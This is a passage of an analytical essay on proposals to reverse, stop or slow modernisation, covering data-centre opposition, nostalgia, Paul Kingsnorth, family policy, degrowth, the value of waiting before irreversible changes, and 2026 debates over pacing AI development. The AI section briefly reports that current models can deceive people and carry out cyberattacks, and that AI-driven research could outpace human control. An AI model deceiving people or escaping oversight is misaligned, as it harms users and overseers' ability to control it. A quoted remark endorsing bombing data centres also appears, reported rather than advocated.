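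Values may matter more to opponents of data centres than their stated reasons suggest. Someone who dislikes AI, or doesn't want farmland to become an industrial site, may talk about water because neighbours of every opinion care about it. Developers could test this by offering binding guarantees that they will pay for their own power lines, recycle their cooling water and publish air quality measurements. If opponents then changed their minds, bills and pollution were probably their real concern. Those who still objected, and who would object just as much to a data centre three states away, would be disagreeing about values.

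The reasons reported so far suggest that loss of income and uncertainty about harm best explain these votes. To measure the effect of bias, researchers would need to survey the same residents before and after a data centre opens, preferably in a place that voted against it but got it anyway, as happened with Gothenburg's charge. If opposition faded while bills rose and the wells ran lower, the residents would have got used to a real loss.

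## Proposals to slow, stop or reverse modernisation

People who vote against a data centre mostly want their town to stay as it is. Others want to bring back a way of living that has ended, and some would accept something new if it came more slowly. These proposals differ and need different arguments, though opponents may call all of them nostalgic.

Someone who wants employers to go back to paying wages in notes and coins wants to reverse the decline of cash. Someone who wants a permanent law that every shop must take cash is trying to stop the decline partway. A campaigner who would let shops refuse cash in ten years' time, once more of the people who depend on it have learned to pay by card, only wants to slow the change and may even look forward to its completion.

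| Proposal | What its supporters need to show | The main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse: restore an earlier arrangement | It was better than what replaced it, would work today, and is worth the cost of going back | Memory flatters it, and the conditions it depended on have gone |
| Stop: keep the present arrangement | It is better than anything further change would lead to | It would be a coincidence if the best arrangement were the one we happen to have |
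| Slow: reach the new arrangement later | People will use the extra time for something worth more than the benefits they go without | Nobody will use the time well, or others will go ahead anyway |

Stopping modernisation can be harder to defend than reversing it, though it sounds more moderate. People have lived under the earlier arrangement and left records of it, but nobody has seen most of the later arrangements that a permanent stop would rule out. Slowing needs the least justification, because its supporters don't have to know whether the new arrangement is better. They only have to show that people will know more or be better prepared later. A ban with a review date is therefore closer to slowing than to stopping.

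### The case against going back

Put as strongly as possible, the argument against restoration runs like this:

1. Causes that have nothing to do with value, such as fading bad memories, familiarity and how old a person was at the time, produce the wish to go back.
2. People who compare the old arrangement with the present leave out much of what was bad about it.
3. The conditions that sustained the old arrangement have gone, so restoring it wouldn't bring back what people liked about it.
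4. The wish therefore gives us no good reason to restore the old arrangement.

Supporting one premise doesn't establish the others. A historian who feels no nostalgia may study the court records and infant deaths and conclude that village life was better. She would still have to explain how a village of small farms could support itself today, when one combine harvester does the work of dozens of labourers.

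People who use this argument tend to overestimate what it proves. Explaining why someone holds a view doesn't refute it. Suppose the records alone give a 30% chance that life in some town was better in 1975. If causes unrelated to value entirely explain the residents' wish to go back, the wish has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 30%. The explanation removes one reason to think the past was better without giving us any reason to think it was worse.

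A more complete comparison of past and present could still favour the past in some respects. Some earlier arrangements can be revived, while others depended on conditions that no longer exist. Eastern Germans could revive a brand of cola because it needed only a recipe and a bottling plant, but they couldn't have revived guaranteed jobs in the same way, because those depended on a state that owned the factories.

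People who favour change have biases of their own. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, and two colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than forecast, and railways cost 45% more on average. Companies also profit from what they sell, as General Motors did from leaded petrol. The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis used the term "chronological snobbery" for the assumption that an idea is discredited because it is out of date. The Stockholm surveys found that people forget they once opposed a change, so people may remember past changes as more popular than they were.

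If we discount both sides' opinions for bias, we have to go back to the records, the experiments and the reasons people give.

### Paul Kingsnorth's Machine

The English novelist and essayist Paul Kingsnorth published *Against the Machine* in September 2025. When Sayers (2025) asked him in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?* whether he hated modernity, Kingsnorth replied that "the easy answer is yes". In a passage of the book quoted in Charles Carman's *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'* in The New Atlantis, he calls the Machine "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance", so he doesn't mean any one technology. He told Sayers that most cultures have rested on "four Ps" (people, place, prayer and the past), which the modern world replaces with consumerism, ideology and technology.

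Kingsnorth would rather draw on "the best of the past" to build small cultures from the bottom up than return to a particular date. He warned Sayers against picking a period and romanticising it, since every period had the usual human problems. He also suspects that people who defend a 1950s style of conservatism wouldn't want to live in it. Mere Orthodoxy's *Imagining Life Outside the Machine* compares him with the historian Christopher Lasch, who also looked to popular radicals of the past for moral inspiration. Drawing on the past for ideas is easier to defend than restoring a period, because an idea can inspire people even if the period it came from was grim.

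Kingsnorth's argument is also harder to assess. Carman thinks some of its largest claims are too vague to be right or wrong, and he asks who is free of the Machine if any drive for ambition and control is a sign of it. Kingsnorth follows the critic Lewis Mumford in finding a machine society in the Egypt of the pharaohs, and he also finds the Machine in London cafés where customers must scan a code to see the menu. If the definition is that wide, there may be no civilisation without the Machine to go back to.

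Some of what Kingsnorth writes supports the claim that his longing has causes unrelated to value. *Kingsnorth (and Lewis) on nostalgia and progress* quotes an earlier essay in which he describes his preferred old world as an awkward mixture of hunter-gatherer life before farming and rural England before the First World War, though nobody ever lived in both. He adds that people become writers because the worlds in their childhood books were more exciting than the one they lived in. He calls nostalgia "a rational response to a world heading in the wrong direction" and a possible first step towards restoration, but later in the essay he treats both nostalgia and belief in progress as traps.

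Kingsnorth also complains that if you suggest a street of independent shops might have been better than one giant superstore, people tell you "that's just nostalgia". He is right to object, because the suggestion is a claim about shops, and anyone who doubts it can compare the prices, the opening hours and how often customers stop to talk.

The blog post that quotes him also quotes Lewis, who wrote that if you are on the wrong road, progress means turning round and walking back. This is a good answer to people who think that going back is foolish by definition. But unlike most walkers, a society often can't count on the road behind still being there. We also can't tell from the comparison whether we took a wrong turning.

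City Journal's reviewer accuses Kingsnorth of "nostalgia for the mud" and of painting a rosy picture of centuries in which hardship greatly outweighed any treats. A more sympathetic review on Substack, *Against The Machine*, opens with the fear that billions of people would die if he got his way. That is plausible if everyone had to live without machines, since roughly half the world's people now eat food grown with factory-made nitrogen fertiliser.

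Both objections are weaker against a few people who choose to withdraw. Kingsnorth told Sayers that each person has to draw their own lines, and that he will never use an AI. A family that gives up smartphones and supermarkets only has to show that the life suits them, and they can still go to hospital if a child falls ill. Kingsnorth goes much further when he says that it would be a good idea to bomb data centres if they were developing superhuman AI, though he expects that somebody would rebuild them. He bases this proposal on the danger of the technology, so it does not depend on whether life was better before computers.

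### Restoring the married family

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation in Washington, published *Saving America by Saving the Family* (Severino, Richards and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a national effort to "restore the natural family", meaning married parents who raise their own children. Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, said he was "pretty confident" that the Trump administration would be open to the proposals (Catholic News Agency, 2026).

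Severino and colleagues point out that about three quarters of American households included a married couple in the 1950s and early 1960s, and fewer than half do now. Unmarried mothers have 40% of the country's babies. Women had 1.59 children on average in 2024, well below the 2.1 needed to keep the population steady. Severino and colleagues mainly blame the welfare programmes of the 1960s, which they say penalise couples for marrying, and new norms about sex, marriage and divorce. They suggest presuming that if "trends, policies, and influences" caused the decline, others can undo it.

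Undoing the change that caused a decline may not reverse it. The fall in fertility may also have other causes. Severino and colleagues write that fertility had been falling since the Industrial Revolution and recovered only between the Depression and the end of the baby boom. If so, the 1950s were an exception, and the welfare programmes of the 1960s can't explain a fall that began more than a century earlier. South Korea never had those programmes, and women there now have fewer than one child each on average.

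The family of the 1950s also depended on conditions that few people would want back. No federal law stopped private employers from refusing to hire women or paying them less than men, and American regulators didn't approve the first contraceptive pill until 1960. The number of married couples at the time also doesn't show how many spouses wanted to leave. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2006 that domestic violence and suicide among women fell in American states that began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent.

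Severino and colleagues look back further than the 1950s, to the signers of the Declaration of Independence. Of the 56 men, 54 married, and they had 337 children, about six each. Thomas Jefferson and his wife Martha had six, only two of whom reached adulthood, and Martha died at 33, a few months after the last birth. A couple today can have six children with much less fear that any of them will die young, but parents who expect their children to live also have less reason to have six.

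None of this answers their main argument, which is that research has found children raised by married parents do better on average than children raised in any other arrangement. If marriage itself makes the difference, that matters whether or not anyone longs for the 1950s. But couples who marry tend to have more money and get on better than couples who don't, so children whose parents marry only because of a new tax credit might gain much less than the averages suggest.

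Getting more couples to marry is also difficult. In the 2000s, the US government funded Building Strong Families, an experiment with more than 5,000 unmarried couples who were expecting a baby or had just had one. Researchers offered classes in relationship skills to some of the couples, chosen at random. Three years later, those couples were no more likely to be married than the rest. The experiment did not test paying couples to marry, so a large enough payment might still work.

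The case for some of Heritage's proposals doesn't depend on the past having been better. If a mother would lose $5,000 a year in benefits by marrying her child's father, someone with no view on whether life was better in 1955 could still think the government shouldn't penalise her for marrying. The Daily Economy's *Saving the Family Should Start with Sound Money* accepts that repealing some existing rules can help families, but predicts that subsidies for traditional family life will have many unintended consequences. McCloskey (2026), in *The Heritage Foundation Sees the Family Crisis*, objects that the plan does too little for working mothers and non-traditional families. Severino and colleagues accept that some of their proposals may not work as they expect.

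### Degrowth

Supporters of degrowth want rich countries to use less energy and fewer materials. Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist who wrote *Less Is More* (2020), defines degrowth as a planned reduction in this use that brings the economy back into balance with the living world while reducing inequality and improving people's lives. He would shrink industries such as fast fashion, advertising and arms, and expand health care and renewable energy.

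Degrowth would reduce a quantity, such as energy use, without returning a country to an earlier era. A country could cut its energy use to its 1970 level and still have vaccines, the internet and a four-day week. Once it reached a sustainable level, it would try to stay there, so degrowth eventually becomes a proposal to stop growth rather than reverse it. Other kinds of change could continue. John Stuart Mill welcomed the idea of an economy that no longer grew, and thought it would leave as much room as ever for moral and social progress.

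Hickel describes the century and a half after the Black Death, when wages rose, as a golden age for European workers. But wages rose because the plague had killed a third or more of the population and made labour scarce, so the period is a poor model to copy.

His case for degrowth doesn't depend on it. It depends mostly on a forecast that rich economies can't keep growing and still reduce environmental damage fast enough. In 2023, Jefim Vogel and Hickel found that eleven rich countries had cut their carbon emissions between 2013 and 2019 while their economies grew. At those rates, the countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. Critics can answer that the cuts may speed up as clean power gets cheaper, and that a shrinking economy has less money to replace its power stations and boilers.

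Branko Milanović, an economist who studies global inequality, makes a different objection. If the world economy stops growing, poor people can become richer only if others become poorer. In a world with one rich person who has an income of 50 and four poor people with 5 each, the average is 14. Raising the poor to that average without growth means cutting the rich person's income to 14. Milanović doubts that voters in rich countries would accept cuts on that scale.

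Hickel and Dylan Sullivan replied in 2024 that people don't need a high income to live decently. They calculated that the world could provide decent housing, food, health care and transport for 8.5 billion people with about 30% of the energy and materials it uses now. That may be physically possible, but it would require an enormous change in what economies produce and who gets it. There is little research on how to bring this about. In 2024, Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies of degrowth and judged that almost 90% offered opinions rather than analysis.

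### When it pays to wait

Some people want to slow a change that they expect to be good. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason for this in 1974, using the example of building on a natural area. If nobody can undo a change, and people will know more about its effects later, waiting has a value of its own, even for somebody who doesn't mind risk.

Suppose scientists have altered a mosquito so that it can't carry malaria. Once they release it, it will spread through the wild population and nobody will be able to recall it. The authorities can release it now or spend five years studying it first. Releasing it now would prevent some malaria during those five years, a benefit worth 10 points. After that, there is a 70% chance the mosquito will do good worth 100 points and a 30% chance it will do harm worth 150. The study would show which.

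| Choice | If the mosquito is good (70%) | If it is harmful (30%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to undo it | 10 + 100 = 110 | 10 − 150 = −140 | 35 |
| Wait five years, then release only if it is good | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Release now, if it could be withdrawn after five years | 10 + 100 = 110 | 10 | 80 |

Releasing the mosquito now is better than never releasing it, since the expected value is 35 rather than 0. But waiting is twice as good as releasing it now, because it avoids an expected loss of 45 (30% of 150) and allows only 10 in preventable harm from malaria. If the delay would allow more than 45 in such harm, the authorities shouldn't wait. They also shouldn't wait if they could withdraw the mosquito later, because they could study it in use and remove it before it did any harm.

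Waiting also helps only if the authorities learn something from it. If they learned nothing in the five years, they would face the same gamble at the end, but it would be worth only 25, 10 points less than now. If the study gave the right answer 80% of the time and they followed it, waiting would be worth (0.7 × 0.8 × 100) − (0.3 × 0.2 × 150), or 47. At 70% accuracy, it would be worth about 35, the same as releasing the mosquito now.

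This calculation depends on how we count the harm caused by delay, but not on whether life was better before the new mosquito. Harm from delay can be as permanent as harm from the mosquito. A child who dies of malaria in the third year of the study can't be helped by a release in the fifth. The opportunity to release the mosquito may also disappear. If there were a 50% chance that a new government would ban it for good during the study, waiting would be worth only 35 and would lose its advantage.

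The argument for delaying a change in order to study it gives no reason to wait once the study is over. People who ask for a delay should therefore say what they hope to find out and how long it will take, or others will reasonably suspect that they want to stop the change. But studying a change while it spreads is different from delaying it until the research is done. The makers of leaded petrol suspended sales in 1925 while the Surgeon General's committee investigated, but resumed them in 1926 without waiting for the further research the committee had recommended.

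### Slowing the development of AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories expect that AI systems may soon do much of the research that improves AI, and they fear that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

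Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has argued for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the dangers of that period's models to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them, and he thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei also knows the harm delay can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

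*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation to slow AI development but says that stopping or pausing it would be neither feasible nor desirable. One of the measures would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

His critics mostly disagree with him about who would pay for the delay, who should control it and how long it needs to be. VandeHei and Allen quote David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying and small ones can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition between the companies is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently ahead. Lifland (2026), in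 *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days after training each of its most advanced models before using it to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver has to stop the car rather than just slow down a little.

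Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI will reach a critical level of capability after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days add 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, unless companies would have spent some of that time on testing anyway. That is close to the year or two that Amodei says would help, but much less than the many years that Lifland thinks researchers need.
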